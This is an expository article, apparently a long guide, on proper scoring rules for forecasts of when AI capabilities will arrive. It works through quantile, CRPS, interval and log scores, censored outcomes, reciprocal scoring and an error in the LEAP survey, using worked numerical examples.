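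| Forecaster | 25% date | 50% date | 75% date | Sum, in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| C | 1.50 | 3.50 | 4.25 | 9.25 |

B scores better because the event came soon. A's and B's medians were each a year off, but A's 75% date was five years late.

Twice the average quantile score over evenly spaced levels approximates the CRPS, and the approximation improves with more levels. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) gives this formula for the weighted interval score that COVID-19 forecasting projects used. With only the three quartiles, the formula gives 1.33, 0.83 and 6.17 years for A, B and C, which is fairly close to the exact CRPS and requires no assumption about the shape of their curves.

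### The interval score

Some forecasters give only a range, such as "a 50% chance that it happens between years 2 and 8". For a central interval from l to u that leaves out a probability α, half on each side, the interval score is

(u − l) + (2/α)(l − x) if x < l, or + (2/α)(x − u) if x > u.

The loss is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For a 50% interval, the penalty is 4 points for each year outside. A's interval contains year 3, so A's loss is the width, 6. B's loss is 3. C's loss is 23, made up of 15 for the width and 8 for missing by two years. The score is proper because it is 2/α times the sum of the quantile scores at the two ends.

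Choosing the narrowest intervals among those that contain the outcome often enough can favor a worse forecasting method. Gneiting and Raftery show this with 100,000 simulated forecasts of a series whose uncertainty varied from step to step. They compared three ways of producing 95% intervals, all of which contained the outcome about 95% of the time. The narrowest intervals had an average width of 3.79, against 4.00 for intervals based on the true distribution. But they had a worse interval score, 10.64 against 9.55, because that method gave its shortest intervals when uncertainty was greatest.

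The penalties also help with feedback. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* splits the weighted interval score into spread, overprediction and underprediction. Of C's 23 points, 15 come from the width and 8 from dates that were too late.

### The log score

The log score of a forecast with density f is ln f(x), where x is the date the event happened, and higher scores are better. A, B and C had densities of 0.124, 0.120 and 0.065 per year at year 3, so their log scores are −2.08, −2.12 and −2.73. A has the best score, slightly ahead of B.

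The proof that it is proper rests on the inequality ln u ≤ u − 1, which is an equality only at u = 1. A forecaster who believes f and reports g expects to gain, compared with honesty,

∫ f ln(g/f) dt ≤ ∫ f (g/f − 1) dt = ∫ g dt − ∫ f dt = 0.

Both densities integrate to 1, so the gain can't be positive. This argument depends on the logarithm. Using the density itself as the score, with higher still better, encourages forecasters to concentrate probability on the date they think most likely.

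The log score penalizes misplaced confidence severely. If a forecaster gave zero probability to the period in which the event happened, their score is minus infinity, and no number of good forecasts can make up for it.

Gneiting and Raftery tested how much the choice of scoring rule matters with 16,015 records of sea-level pressure forecasts. Each forecast came from five runs of a weather model that agreed too closely, so they multiplied the spread by a factor r and looked for the r that gave the best average score. The best r was 1.62 under the CRPS and 2.41 under the log score. The typical error was 1.55 times the typical spread. The log score's r was much higher because of a few cases in which the five runs almost coincided and were wrong. Using the density itself as the score, which is improper, led to r = 0.05, or almost no uncertainty.

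### Squared error and the mean

If a survey asks for one "best guess" and scores it by squared error, it elicits the mean. For a report r and a belief with mean μ,

E(x − r)² = Var(x) + (μ − r)²,

which is smallest at r = μ. Murphy and colleagues use squared error for LEAP's point estimates, such as the percentage of panelists who will consider hallucination a serious limitation of AI in 2030. Those answers lie between 0 and 100%, so the mean is well behaved.

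Dates have no upper limit, and the mean of a forecast depends heavily on the latest dates in it. A's median is 4 years but the mean is 6.8, and A gives a 70% chance that the event comes before the mean. The mean also depends on the part of the curve that A never described. The gamma curve fitted earlier to A's three answers has a mean between 5 and 6 years, rather than 6.8. Moving 1% of the probability to a date 1,000 years away adds about ten years to the mean and hardly changes the median.

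The mean is infinite for some plausible beliefs. Suppose the chance of still waiting after t years is 4/(4 + t). The median is 4 years, like A's, but the chance of a long wait shrinks too slowly for the mean to be finite. The mean is also infinite for any forecaster who sees even a tiny chance that the capability never arrives. Under squared error, the honest answer in these cases would be "infinity". Absolute error, which is twice the quantile score at the 50% level, is the better choice for a single date because it elicits the median.

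### Years or doublings

Counting errors in years treats a forecast of year 8 for an event in year 3 the same as a forecast of year 28 for an event in year 23, though many people would say the first is worse. Converting dates to log₂ years before scoring them measures errors in doublings, so the first forecast is 1.4 doublings too late and the second is only 0.3 doublings too late.

The change of scale reverses the result for A and B:

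| Score | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile scores, years | 2.00 | 1.25 | 9.25 | B |
| Quantile scores, doublings | 0.71 | 0.79 | 2.11 | A |
| CRPS, years | 1.21 | 0.72 | 5.18 | B |
| CRPS, doublings | 0.39 | 0.44 | 1.08 | A |
| 50% interval score, years | 6 | 3 | 23 | B |
| 50% interval score, doublings | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.95 | A and B |
| Log score, density per year | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.73 | A |
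| Log score, density per doubling | −1.35 | −1.39 | −2.00 | A |

When time is measured in years, most of A's penalty comes from a 75% date that was five years late. Measured in doublings, that error shrinks, and B is penalized more for saying year 1 when the event came in year 3. Switching from years to doublings raises every log score by 0.73, so the gaps between forecasters stay the same. Bosse and colleagues note that this holds for any transformation that keeps dates in order, so the log score doesn't require choosing a scale.

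All of these scores remain proper. Gneiting and Raftery prove that the quantile score still elicits the honest quantile if the organiser replaces every date t with s(t), for any function s that never decreases. On a log scale, for example, the 25% date stays the 25% date because an event before year 2 is also before log₂ 2. Means don't have this property. Squared error on log dates elicits the geometric mean, which for A is 4 years, rather than the arithmetic mean of 6.8.

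Changing the scale of the CRPS changes how much weight each date gets. On a logarithmic scale, the Brier score at date t gets a weight proportional to 1/t, so a year near the start counts more than a year near the end. An agency that mostly cares about the next five years could give those years most of the weight, and the score would stay proper as long as the weights were fixed in advance.

Bosse and colleagues compared the two scales on forecasts submitted to the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Taking logarithms changed the ranking of the models and gave more weight to missed upswings and less to missed downturns. The researchers recommend reporting scores on both scales, but an organiser who awards prizes has to choose one.

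Logarithms also exaggerate small differences close to the starting date. An event after one day and an event after one month are almost five doublings apart, but hardly anyone would want a large part of the score to depend on that difference. Bosse and colleagues added 1 to their case counts before taking logarithms, partly because some counts were zero. Adding one year to every date in the example gives quantile scores of 0.56 for A and 0.54 for B, which puts B ahead again. Specifying a "logarithmic scale" is therefore not enough. The organiser should publish the exact formula, including the starting date and any constant, before the first forecast comes in, so that nobody can decide the winner by choosing the formula afterward.

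### Whether a near miss deserves credit

The log score is *local*, meaning it depends only on the forecast's density at the date the event happened. The CRPS and the quantile score are sensitive to distance, so they penalize probability placed near that date less than probability placed far from it.

Suppose an event happens at 3 years, and consider two new forecasters. D spreads 50% evenly between 2.5 and 3.5 years and the other 50% evenly between 19.5 and 20.5 years. E spreads 100% evenly between 3.5 and 4.5 years. D has the better log score, −0.69 against minus infinity, because D gave a good chance to what happened and E ruled it out. But E has the better CRPS, 0.83 years against 4.29, because E was only about a year off.

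In an essay about its scoring system, Metaculus gives arguments for both kinds of rule. Distance-sensitive scores favor predictions nearer the outcome, and many users found it counterintuitive that local scores don't. But distance-sensitive scores are somewhat more complex, and many people find them unintuitive for forecasts with two peaks, like D's. The staff surveyed users in the hope of settling the matter, but opinions were fairly evenly split, and Metaculus kept the local score it had always used.

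The statistician José Bernardo made the theoretical case for local scores in 1979, arguing that only the probability given to a small interval around the truth should count. He also showed that, under mild conditions, the log score is essentially the only proper score of this kind. Gneiting and Raftery find his premise debatable and note that atmospheric scientists have argued the opposite.

If a capability arrives in 2030, an agency that prepared for 2031 is in a much better position than one that prepared for 2045. This is a practical argument for a scoring rule that gives more credit for probability placed close to the actual date. The argument depends on what the forecasts are for, though. If the purpose is to decide which of two theories of AI progress fits the evidence better, the log score is a natural choice, because the difference between two log scores is the logarithm of the likelihood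 ratio.

Surveys that collect only quantiles have a stronger reason to avoid the log score. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* notes that a log score for such answers would require some method of interpolation. In the three-forecaster example, whether A or B wins depends on that method. With log-normal curves, A wins with a score of −2.08 to B's −2.12. With gamma curves fitted to the same quartiles, as AI Impacts fits them, B wins with −2.00 to A's −2.19. Neither forecaster chose either curve, so the log score is fairer on a platform where people draw or approve the full distribution.

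### What LEAP and Metaculus use

In LEAP, Murphy and colleagues score probabilities with the Brier score, quantiles with the S-score and point estimates with squared error. The quantile scores worked out above therefore apply to LEAP questions that ask for quartiles of a date.

As of August 2026, Metaculus scores date questions by the log of the probability density the forecaster gave to the actual date. It adds a uniform density to every forecast, equal to 1% of a flat forecast's density over the question's range, so that nobody can score minus infinity. If the event falls before or after the range, the score uses the total probability the forecaster placed on that side, as in a yes/no question. The staff prefer log scores to Brier scores even for yes/no questions, because log scores are more sensitive to differences between small probabilities, and Metaculus wants to forecast rare but consequential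 events.

Users see two scores based on the log score, and higher is better for both. The Baseline score compares a forecast with a flat distribution. The Peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question. If A, B and C were the only participants, their Peer scores before rescaling would be 0.34, 0.28 and −0.63, which add up to zero apart from rounding.

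Metaculus also averages scores over the time a question is open. Forecasters get zero for any period before their first forecast, and everyone gets zero for the time between an early resolution and the scheduled closing date. The second rule can make a correct forecast look poor, but it stops forecasters from gaining by starting close to 100% and going lower later. They could gain this way if the average covered only the days up to resolution, because a question such as "Will this happen before 2030?" can resolve early only if the answer is yes.

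### Questions of unequal difficulty

When scores in years are averaged over several questions, questions about more distant dates dominate. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, show that the CRPS weights errors in proportion to the uncertainty of the quantity. If one capability is about 2 years away and another about 40, with similar relative uncertainty, the same relative error counts 20 times as much on the second. The log score weights the two errors equally. Bolin and Wallin add that unequal weights are sometimes desirable, for example when larger numbers represent more people.

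Some questions are harder than others, so scores are hard to compare between people who answered different questions. One solution, which the Peer score uses, is to subtract a benchmark such as the average score of the other forecasters. The benchmark doesn't depend on the forecaster's own report, so subtracting it doesn't change which report gives the best expected score.

Dividing by a benchmark is riskier. Meteorologists often use *skill scores*. The Brier version divides the forecaster's average score by that of a reference forecast and subtracts the result from 1. Higher is better, and a perfect forecaster gets 1. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper. Suppose the reference forecast for a single question is 10%. Its Brier score is 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it does not, so dividing by it penalizes errors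 81 times as heavily when the event does not happen. Someone who believes the probability is 30% then gets the best expected score by reporting about 0.5%. The distortion fades when the average covers many independent questions, because the reference's average score hardly depends on any one outcome.

Normalising each question separately does not have this benefit. Murphy and colleagues adjust LEAP scores across questions before awarding prizes, using the mean and standard deviation of scores, often after limiting extreme values. They left the full method for a later update. If the standard deviation is calculated from one question's scores after the outcome is known, it can distort incentives in a similar way. On a yes/no question where most panelists forecast close to 10%, Brier scores vary about nine times as much if the event happens as if it does not. When scores are divided by that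 standard deviation, someone who believes the probability is 30% would do best by reporting about 5%. Murphy and colleagues also warn that large prizes for top performers can encourage more extreme forecasts, even under a proper score.

It is safer to choose the adjustment before anyone knows the outcome. For dates, a logarithmic scale already makes near and distant questions more comparable. An organiser can also divide each question's score by a constant taken from an earlier survey. A third option is Bolin and Wallin's scaled CRPS, which measures the error relative to the spread of the forecaster's distribution and adds a penalty for a wide spread. It is proper and gives equal weight to questions with different amounts of uncertainty, but Bosse and colleagues find it harder to interpret than the ordinary CRPS.

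### Matching the rule to the answer

| What forecasters give | Suitable score | What to fix in advance |
|---|---|---|
| A probability for one date | Brier score | The date |
| Probabilities for several dates | Sum of Brier scores | The dates and their weights |
| Quartiles or other quantiles | Sum of quantile scores | The time scale |
| One central range | Interval score | The probability inside the range and the time scale |
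| A full curve, with credit for near misses | CRPS | The time scale and the last date |
| A full curve, without credit for near misses | Log score | The minimum density |
| A single date | Absolute error, after asking for the median | The time scale |

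## Scoring forecasts whose outcome is not yet known

Organisers often want to score date forecasts before all the events have happened. A question whose event has not yet happened is *censored*, meaning that its date is known only to fall after the day of scoring. Setting such questions aside until they resolve makes good forecasters look bad and gives them a reason to misreport.

### What goes wrong when open questions are dropped

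Suppose well-calibrated forecasters give each of 100 events a median arrival time of 10 years. Suppose also that the hazard is constant, so an event that has not happened yet always has the same chance (about 6.7%) of happening in the next year. The chance that an event happens within 3 years is then 1 − 2^(−3/10), or 18.8%, so about 19 of the 100 happen by then.

The forecasts implied that about 19 of the 100 events would arrive by year 3, and about 19 did. If the questions are independent, anything from 11 to 27 arrivals would be consistent with good calibration. But anyone who scores only those 19 events will wrongly conclude that the forecasters expected progress far too late, because the events arrived after about a year and a half on average, and all of them arrived before the forecasters' 25% date of 4.2 years.

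*An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* has this problem with its 41 date questions. Seven had resolved, six of them early, and five of those six resolved before the 25% date. The author suspected a selection effect and checked all 41 questions. The community had given four of them a 25% to 50% chance of resolving by the time of the analysis, and one did, which is consistent with those probabilities.

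Dropping open questions also changes what forecasters should say. If organisers announce that they will score in 3 years and ignore every question still open, a forecaster who believes f and reports g has an expected log score of

∫₀³ f(t) ln g(t) dt.

Probability placed after year 3 never improves the score, so the best report keeps the shape of the forecaster's curve before year 3 and scales it up to total 100%, giving g(t) = f(t)/F(3). Forecaster C believes there is only a 12% chance of arrival within 3 years, but C's best report assigns it 100%. This raises C's log score from −2.73 to −0.62 if the event arrives at year 3, and C receives no score if it has not arrived by then.

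The same thing happens with the CRPS. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, simulated 10,000 product failures and five forecasters. The best forecaster had the most information and used it correctly. Another had the same information but predicted failures too early. After 4 months, about 21% of the products had failed. When only those products were scored, the best forecaster had a worse average CRPS (0.32) than the one who predicted failures too early (0.24).

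This error can be harder to notice when forecasters give probabilities for several dates. Suppose they estimate the chance that an event will happen by the end of years 1, 2, 5 and 10, and organisers review the question in year 3, scoring every probability whose outcome they know. The organisers know all four outcomes if the event happened in year 2, but only the first two if it hasn't happened yet. They therefore score the answers for years 5 and 10 only if the event has already happened, so forecasters get the best score on both by answering 100%.

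### Fixing a cut-off in advance

The repair is to choose a cut-off date c before the forecasts come in and treat "not by c" as an outcome in its own right. The log score becomes

ln f(x) if the event happened at x, by the cut-off, and ln[1 − F(c)] if it did not.

To see that this is proper, use the inequality ln u ≤ u − 1 again. A forecaster who believes f and reports g expects to gain, compared with honesty,

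∫₀ᶜ f ln(g/f) dt + [1 − F(c)] ln{[1 − G(c)]/[1 − F(c)]} ≤ [G(c) − F(c)] + [F(c) − G(c)] = 0.

Metaculus' rule for events that fall after a question's range is the same score, with the end of the range as the cut-off.

For the CRPS, the organiser adds up the Brier scores only as far as the cut-off:

∫₀ᶜ [F(t) − 1{x ≤ t}]² dt.

Each date's Brier score is proper on its own, so the total stays proper when the organiser leaves out dates after the cutoff date c. For quantiles, the organiser replaces any forecast or outcome later than c with c itself, then applies the usual quantile score. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) describes the general principle of cutting off the forecast in the same way as the outcome before scoring it.

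If nothing had happened by year 3 in the three-forecaster example, the scores would be:

| Score with a cut-off at year 3 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score (higher is better) | −0.49 | −1.06 | −0.13 |
| CRPS, years (lower is better) | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Sum of quantile scores, years (lower is better) | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

C leads because C gave the most probability to the longest wait. The lead may not last. If the event then came in year 4, the ordinary log scores would be −2.33 for A, −2.56 for B and −2.73 for C.

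Log scores that mix densities with probabilities depend on the unit of time. Measuring density per month instead of per year lowers the score by 2.5 when the event has happened and leaves it unchanged when it hasn't. This doesn't affect comparisons between forecasters who answered the same questions, but it distorts comparisons between forecasters who answered different ones.

A more serious mistake is to use the full CRPS for events that have happened and the shortened one for the rest. Researchers in *survival analysis*, the branch of statistics that deals with times until events such as death or machine failure, have used this mixture under the name survival-CRPS. Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2022) proved in *Survival regression with proper scoring rules and monotonic neural networks* that it is not proper. Dates after the cut-off affect the score only if the event happened before the cut-off,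 and in that case the right probability that it has happened by any of those dates is 100%. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by reporting their honest probabilities up to the cut-off and 100% immediately afterward. In the product-failure simulation, the forecaster who predicted failures too early beat the best forecaster under this score too.

### What a cut-off leaves untested

None of these scores depends on the shape of the forecast after the cut-off. A forecaster who copies C's curve up to year 3, but gives the event no chance of happening after that, gets the same score as C at year 3 whatever the outcome, even though C gives a 50% chance by year 10. Jonkers and colleagues describe the same limit in medical studies, where any estimate of five-year risk is an extrapolation if doctors follow patients for only two years.

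Taggart and colleagues prove that no score with a cut-off can reward an honest report of the mean. Two curves can agree up to the cut-off and still have different means because they differ after it. This problem does not affect quantiles that fall before the cut-off.

But quantiles after the cut-off become almost uninformative. C's quartiles of 5, 10 and 20 years all count as year 3 in the table above, so C gets a perfect 0. Quartiles of 50, 100 and 200 years would have scored the same. In the simulation, Taggart and colleagues compared the 90% dates of two forecasters, one of whom knew more than the other. With a cut-off at 6 months, both dates became 6 months in about 97% of cases, and 10,000 cases were too few to separate the two forecasters reliably, but a run of 500,000 was enough.

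If experts give quartiles of 2039, 2050 and 2065 for a distant AI milestone and the organisers score them in 2030, every expert's quantile score will be zero unless the milestone has already been reached. To get a meaningful score in 2030, the organisers should ask for the probability that the milestone will be reached by then.

The choice of cut-off can also change which forecaster scores better. In one simulation, one forecaster had good information but predicted failure times that were too late, while another had less information but used it correctly. The first had the better CRPS with a cut-off at 6 months (0.38 against 0.44), and the second was slightly ahead at 12 months (0.92 against 0.94). Taggart and colleagues interpret the score as a measure of usefulness to people whose decisions concern dates before the cut-off. An agency planning for the next five years should therefore use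 a five-year cut-off, even if most of the forecast's probability lies beyond it.

Censored forecasts can still be compared usefully if there are enough cases. Taggart and colleagues also compared two systems that forecast when, in the next seven days, Australian rivers would reach flood level. In over 81% of cases, the river did not reach the minor flood level in that time. The CRPS with a cut-off still showed a statistically significant difference between the systems, but the comparison used 665 forecast times at eight locations, which is more data than any collection of AI questions provides.

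### When questions end at different times

Forecasting platforms open questions throughout the year, so questions scored on the same day have different cut-offs. Because the organisers know every cut-off, they can score each question up to its own.

Abandoned questions are harder to score because, when some benchmarks stop publishing results, the questions with known outcomes contain too many early events. Suppose 20% of benchmarks stop by year 1 and 50% by year 3. An event in year 1 is usually recorded, because most benchmarks are still running. But a benchmark that nobody would have beaten by year 3 has only a 50% chance of running long enough to show that.

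The standard correction weights each known outcome by one over the probability that a question is still running at that point. If that probability is 0.8 at year 1 and 0.5 at year 3, a Brier score at year 3 gives an event in year 1 a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and a question still open at year 3 with no event a weight of 1/0.5 = 2. Questions abandoned before year 3 without an event get a weight of zero, and the larger weights on the others compensate for them. Jonkers and colleagues derive similar corrections for the CRPS and the quantile score. The log score needs no weights because its formula is the same whether or not anyone knows when the question would have ended.

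These weights have to come from the history of the questions, not from the forecast being scored. Some earlier methods filled in the missing information from each forecaster's own distribution. In simulations with four patterns of censoring, Jonkers and colleagues tested whether these methods ranked the true distribution above four wrong forecasts. Several of the methods ranked it second under some patterns, and some ranked it last under one pattern. The corrections that did not depend on the forecast ranked the true distribution first every time.

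### Cut-offs that depend on the outcome

Weighting works only if, among questions that match on everything the organisers recorded, abandonment is unrelated to when the event would have happened. A medical study meets the same condition if patients leave because they move house for reasons unrelated to their health, but not if they drop out because they feel worse.

AI benchmarks may well violate this condition, because developers may abandon a test when their systems are close to passing. Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the data generally can't show whether the condition holds, because checking it would require the missing dates. They reviewed 92 papers on survival analysis and found that about 72% used measures that did not match their aims, often without stating any assumption about censoring.

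*Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (Lillelund, Qi and Greiner, 2025) offers a statistical correction based on a *copula*, a formula that links the date of the event to the date of censoring. The method uses the copula to estimate the missing event dates and gives less weight to cases that dropped out early. Across 12 datasets, its version of the Brier score was on average 12–16% closer than the weighted version to the score calculated with every date known. But the user has to assume how the two dates are linked and how strongly. The method still worked fairly well in tests with the wrong formula, though these used thousands of cases.

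With a few dozen AI questions, it is more transparent to calculate the highest and lowest possible arrival rates. Suppose forecasters gave each of 20 capabilities a 40% chance of arriving by year 3. Six arrived, ten did not, and four could not be scored because their tests disappeared. Leaving out those four gives a rate of 6 out of 16, or 38%, which makes the forecasts look very well calibrated. If all four would have arrived in time, the rate is 50%, and if none would have, it is 30%. The organisers can report that range and explain which end they find more plausible. If the tests disappeared because systems had almost passed them, the forecasts probably put arrival too late.

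### Events with only a rough date

Sometimes an event has happened but its date is uncertain. If a team tests systems in year 2 and again in year 4, and only the second test succeeds, the capability arrived between the two tests. The log score then uses the probability of that interval, ln[F(4) − F(2)]. A and B each give the interval 25%, so both score −1.39, although A scored slightly higher than B when the date was known to be exactly year 3. C gives it 13% and scores −2.06.

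Yanagisawa and Akiyama (2026), in *A Strictly Proper Scoring Rule and a Calibration Metric for Interval-Censored Data Analysis*, give the first rigorous proof that this score is strictly proper, under common assumptions about how the intervals arise. The reason is easy to see when the test dates are fixed in advance, because the question is then which of a few periods is correct, and the score is the log of the probability the forecaster gave the correct one.

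The Brier score should likewise use only the test dates. The outcome for year 3 is known only if the event came before year 2 or after year 4. If year 3 were scored only in those cases, A's best answer for it would be 25/(25 + 50), or 33%, instead of the 39% A believes. If a lab chooses when to test, or announces a result only when it suits the lab, the interval may depend on the outcome, and the problem from the last section returns.

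### Predicting another group's forecast

Checking in 2030 whether a capability has arrived provides little evidence about the accuracy of a forecast with a median of 2050. When the outcome is that far off, organisers can score forecasters against each other instead of against the outcome. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose recruiting people with strong track records, dividing them into separate groups and paying each person according to how well they predict the other group's median forecast.

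The hope is that a forecaster who expects the others to research the question carefully will do the same. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with Anna, Bob and Charlie, who forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say 0 without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these is an equilibrium, because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one person in the group always researches the question carefully, they can no longer expect to win by answering 0 or 100 million. This also requires everyone to expect careful research to lead to the same number.

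In the first of two studies, Karger and colleagues asked 1,479 people in June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. Participants gave five quantiles for each. After exclusions, 423 people competed for prizes based on the actual outcomes, 428 competed to match a panel of superforecasters, and 433 could win only a random draw. The researchers then compared the accuracy of the three groups, standardised so that lower is better:

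| Basis for the prize | Median error of the 50% forecasts | Median error of all five quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Actual outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters' answers | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |

For the 50% forecasts, predicting the superforecasters worked as well as predicting the outcome, and both worked better than the random draw. The people scored on outcomes did somewhat better on all five quantiles together (p = 0.03). This comparison is hard to interpret because it sums the squared distances between each quantile and the outcome. Expected squared error is lowest when all five answers equal the mean, so the measure favors narrow forecasts whether or not they are calibrated.

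Conditions in the experiment also favored reciprocal scoring. The 17 superforecasters whose answers served as the target were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes. When a panel is asked about 2050, the outcome won't be known before the tournament ends, and the study can't show how well the method works in that case.

The second study is closer to that case. In summer 2020, two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters estimated US deaths from COVID-19, first as things stood and then under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. Each forecaster's bonus depended on how close their estimates were to the other team's median. The teams worked separately for two weeks and ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Karger and colleagues compared the ranking with later research, with mixed results. The forecasters expected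 bans on large gatherings to have little effect, and later research supported this. They ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy, but several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders.

The forecasts of total deaths, however, could be checked against the outcome. The combined median forecast was 280,000 for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021. The actual figures were about 379,000 for 2020 and 317,000 for just the first nine months of 2021.

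### Rewarding a shared mistake

The COVID-19 forecasts illustrate the main objection to reciprocal scoring, which is that two groups can agree closely and both be wrong. Worse, a forecaster who notices the mistake loses money by correcting it. If she believes a capability will arrive in about 2 years but expects the other group's median to be 10 years, reporting 10 pays her more than reporting 2.

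Karger and colleagues reply that people with excellent records have little reason to expect bias from each other. In their formal model, every forecaster receives an independent signal that is right on average, so the group's average is close to the truth. But that assumption rules out shared error, where the signals are wrong in the same direction. Their argument from track records is also weaker for AI than for elections or oil prices, because nobody has a record on questions that take decades to resolve.

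Karger and colleagues have a separate answer for private information. Suppose a forecaster finds an obscure article and thinks each member of a 50-person team has an independent 10% chance of finding it too. The chance that the whole team misses it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, so the forecaster should take the article into account. This reasoning works for obscure articles but not for an unpublished result inside an AI company, which outsiders have almost no chance of finding. An employee who knows about such a result would score best by ignoring it, even though this is the sort of knowledge that people running an AI survey most want from employees. Karger and colleagues also cite a theoretical result by Waggoner and Chen that games of this kind draw out what the players know in common.

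Forecasters could also be lazy or cheat, for example if friends on opposite teams agreed on their answers in advance. Proposed remedies include anonymous teams, visible contributions to group discussions and prizes for good written reasoning. After the second study, 12 of 19 respondents said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and estimated that their answers differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average.

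An organiser can reduce this problem by asking each person for two forecasts, their own and a prediction of the other group's median, and paying only for the second. People who think the others are biased can then say so without losing money. The method relies on goodwill for people's own forecasts, which earn nothing, but the gap between the two answers shows where forecasters suspect a shared error.

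### Proxies, truth serum and choice matching

*Proxy scoring* replaces the unknown outcome with an estimate that is already available. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, developed a version of the Brier score for this purpose. If q is the report and r the proxy, the loss can be as simple as (q − r)². For a forecaster who expects the proxy to equal p on average, the expected loss is

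(q − p)² + Var(r),

so the best report is whatever the forecaster expects the proxy to be. That is the forecaster's honest probability only if they consider the proxy unbiased. When the proxy is the average of other people's forecasts, the objection about shared mistakes applies in full.

A good proxy has the advantage of being less noisy than the actual outcome. An event with a 70% chance has an outcome variance of 0.21, while a proxy that is typically within 10 percentage points of the right probability has a variance of about 0.01. This may explain why Witkowski and colleagues found proxy scoring competitive with ordinary proper scores on data from a geopolitical tournament when there were few questions.

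*Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks respondents for their own opinion and for a prediction of how common each opinion will be. An opinion scores well if it is more common than the group predicted, so a minority opinion can outscore the majority's. Suppose 30% of a panel says that AGI will arrive before 2040, but the panel predicted, on average, that 20% would. That answer scores ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, and "2040 or later" scores ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. The method assumes that people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, and so expect it to be more common than the rest of the group predicts. Karger and colleagues cite a study in which the method made answers to online surveys more honest.

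In *choice matching*, respondents also pick an answer and predict how others will respond. Part of their score depends on how well the people who picked the same answer predict the group's responses. Someone who thinks AGI will come before 2040 expects the people who really hold that view to make the best predictions, and can be scored with them only by giving the same answer. The proof that this rewards honest answers relies on assumptions about shared starting beliefs, such as that everyone begins with the same estimate of how many respondents are of each type.

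Both methods are designed to encourage sincere answers, so neither will penalise AI researchers if nearly all of them sincerely hold the same mistaken view about 2050. Encouraging sincerity may still be worthwhile in a survey that pays nothing for accuracy.

### The question about rapid progress

LEAP's question about slow, moderate and rapid scenarios also asks people to predict each other's answers. The average of these predictions for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the LEAP report at first wrongly described as the chance of rapid progress.

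titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, credits Yarrow Bouchard with spotting the problem and separates three questions that the report had run together:

- What is the probability that progress will be rapid?
- What is the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer?
- What percentage of the panel will answer "rapid"?

LEAP asked the third question, but a footnote described the second, and the main text reported the answers as if they were to the first. The answers to these questions can differ a lot. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel will choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid and 20% if it is not. Their answer to the second question is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

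For the third question, suppose the same person expects 85% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% to choose it otherwise. LEAP scores this question by squared error, so the person's best answer is the mean, 35%. Under absolute error, the best answer would be the median, 20%. If someone with these expectations answers 23%, that implies they give rapid progress only about a 5% chance, whereas the same answer from someone who expects every panelist to choose correctly implies a 23% chance.

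Probably few respondents reasoned this way. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and didn't end with a reminder of what respondents were being asked. One superforecaster on the panel said publicly that he had misread it.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its description of the result in three places, but this can't establish which question each respondent answered. The number is therefore poor evidence of how likely experts think rapid progress is. The error concerns one of 18 questions, and titotal accepts that the report's main findings don't depend on it.

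Ezra Karger, who co-designed reciprocal scoring and works on LEAP, defended asking panelists to predict how the panel will vote. He argued that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but organisers can count the votes and score forecasts against them. He added that a panelist who will say "rapid" whatever happens can still make an honest prediction about his colleagues. titotal replied that a single number can't separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the panel. An answer of 50% could come from someone who trusts the panel and is unsure about AI, or from someone who thinks the panel will answer at random.

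As a solution, titotal suggests asking directly for the probability of each scenario, then asking separately which answer will be the panel's most common and how many panelists would recognise rapid progress if it happened. Only the last two answers can be scored. Most readers want the scenario probabilities, and asking for them directly means nobody has to infer them from a prediction about votes.

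## Using scores to pay and train forecasters

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. But they also care about money, titles and leaderboard places, and a badly designed reward can favour a dishonest report over an honest one. Organisers can also use scores as feedback to help people forecast better, but this feedback comes slowly for questions about when AI capabilities will arrive.

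### Paying in proportion to the score

Reporting honestly earns a forecaster the most money on average if the payment is linear in the score, so that each extra point of loss reduces the payment by the same amount. Honesty is then the best strategy for a forecaster who is *risk-neutral*, which means caring only about the average payment and not about how much it varies.

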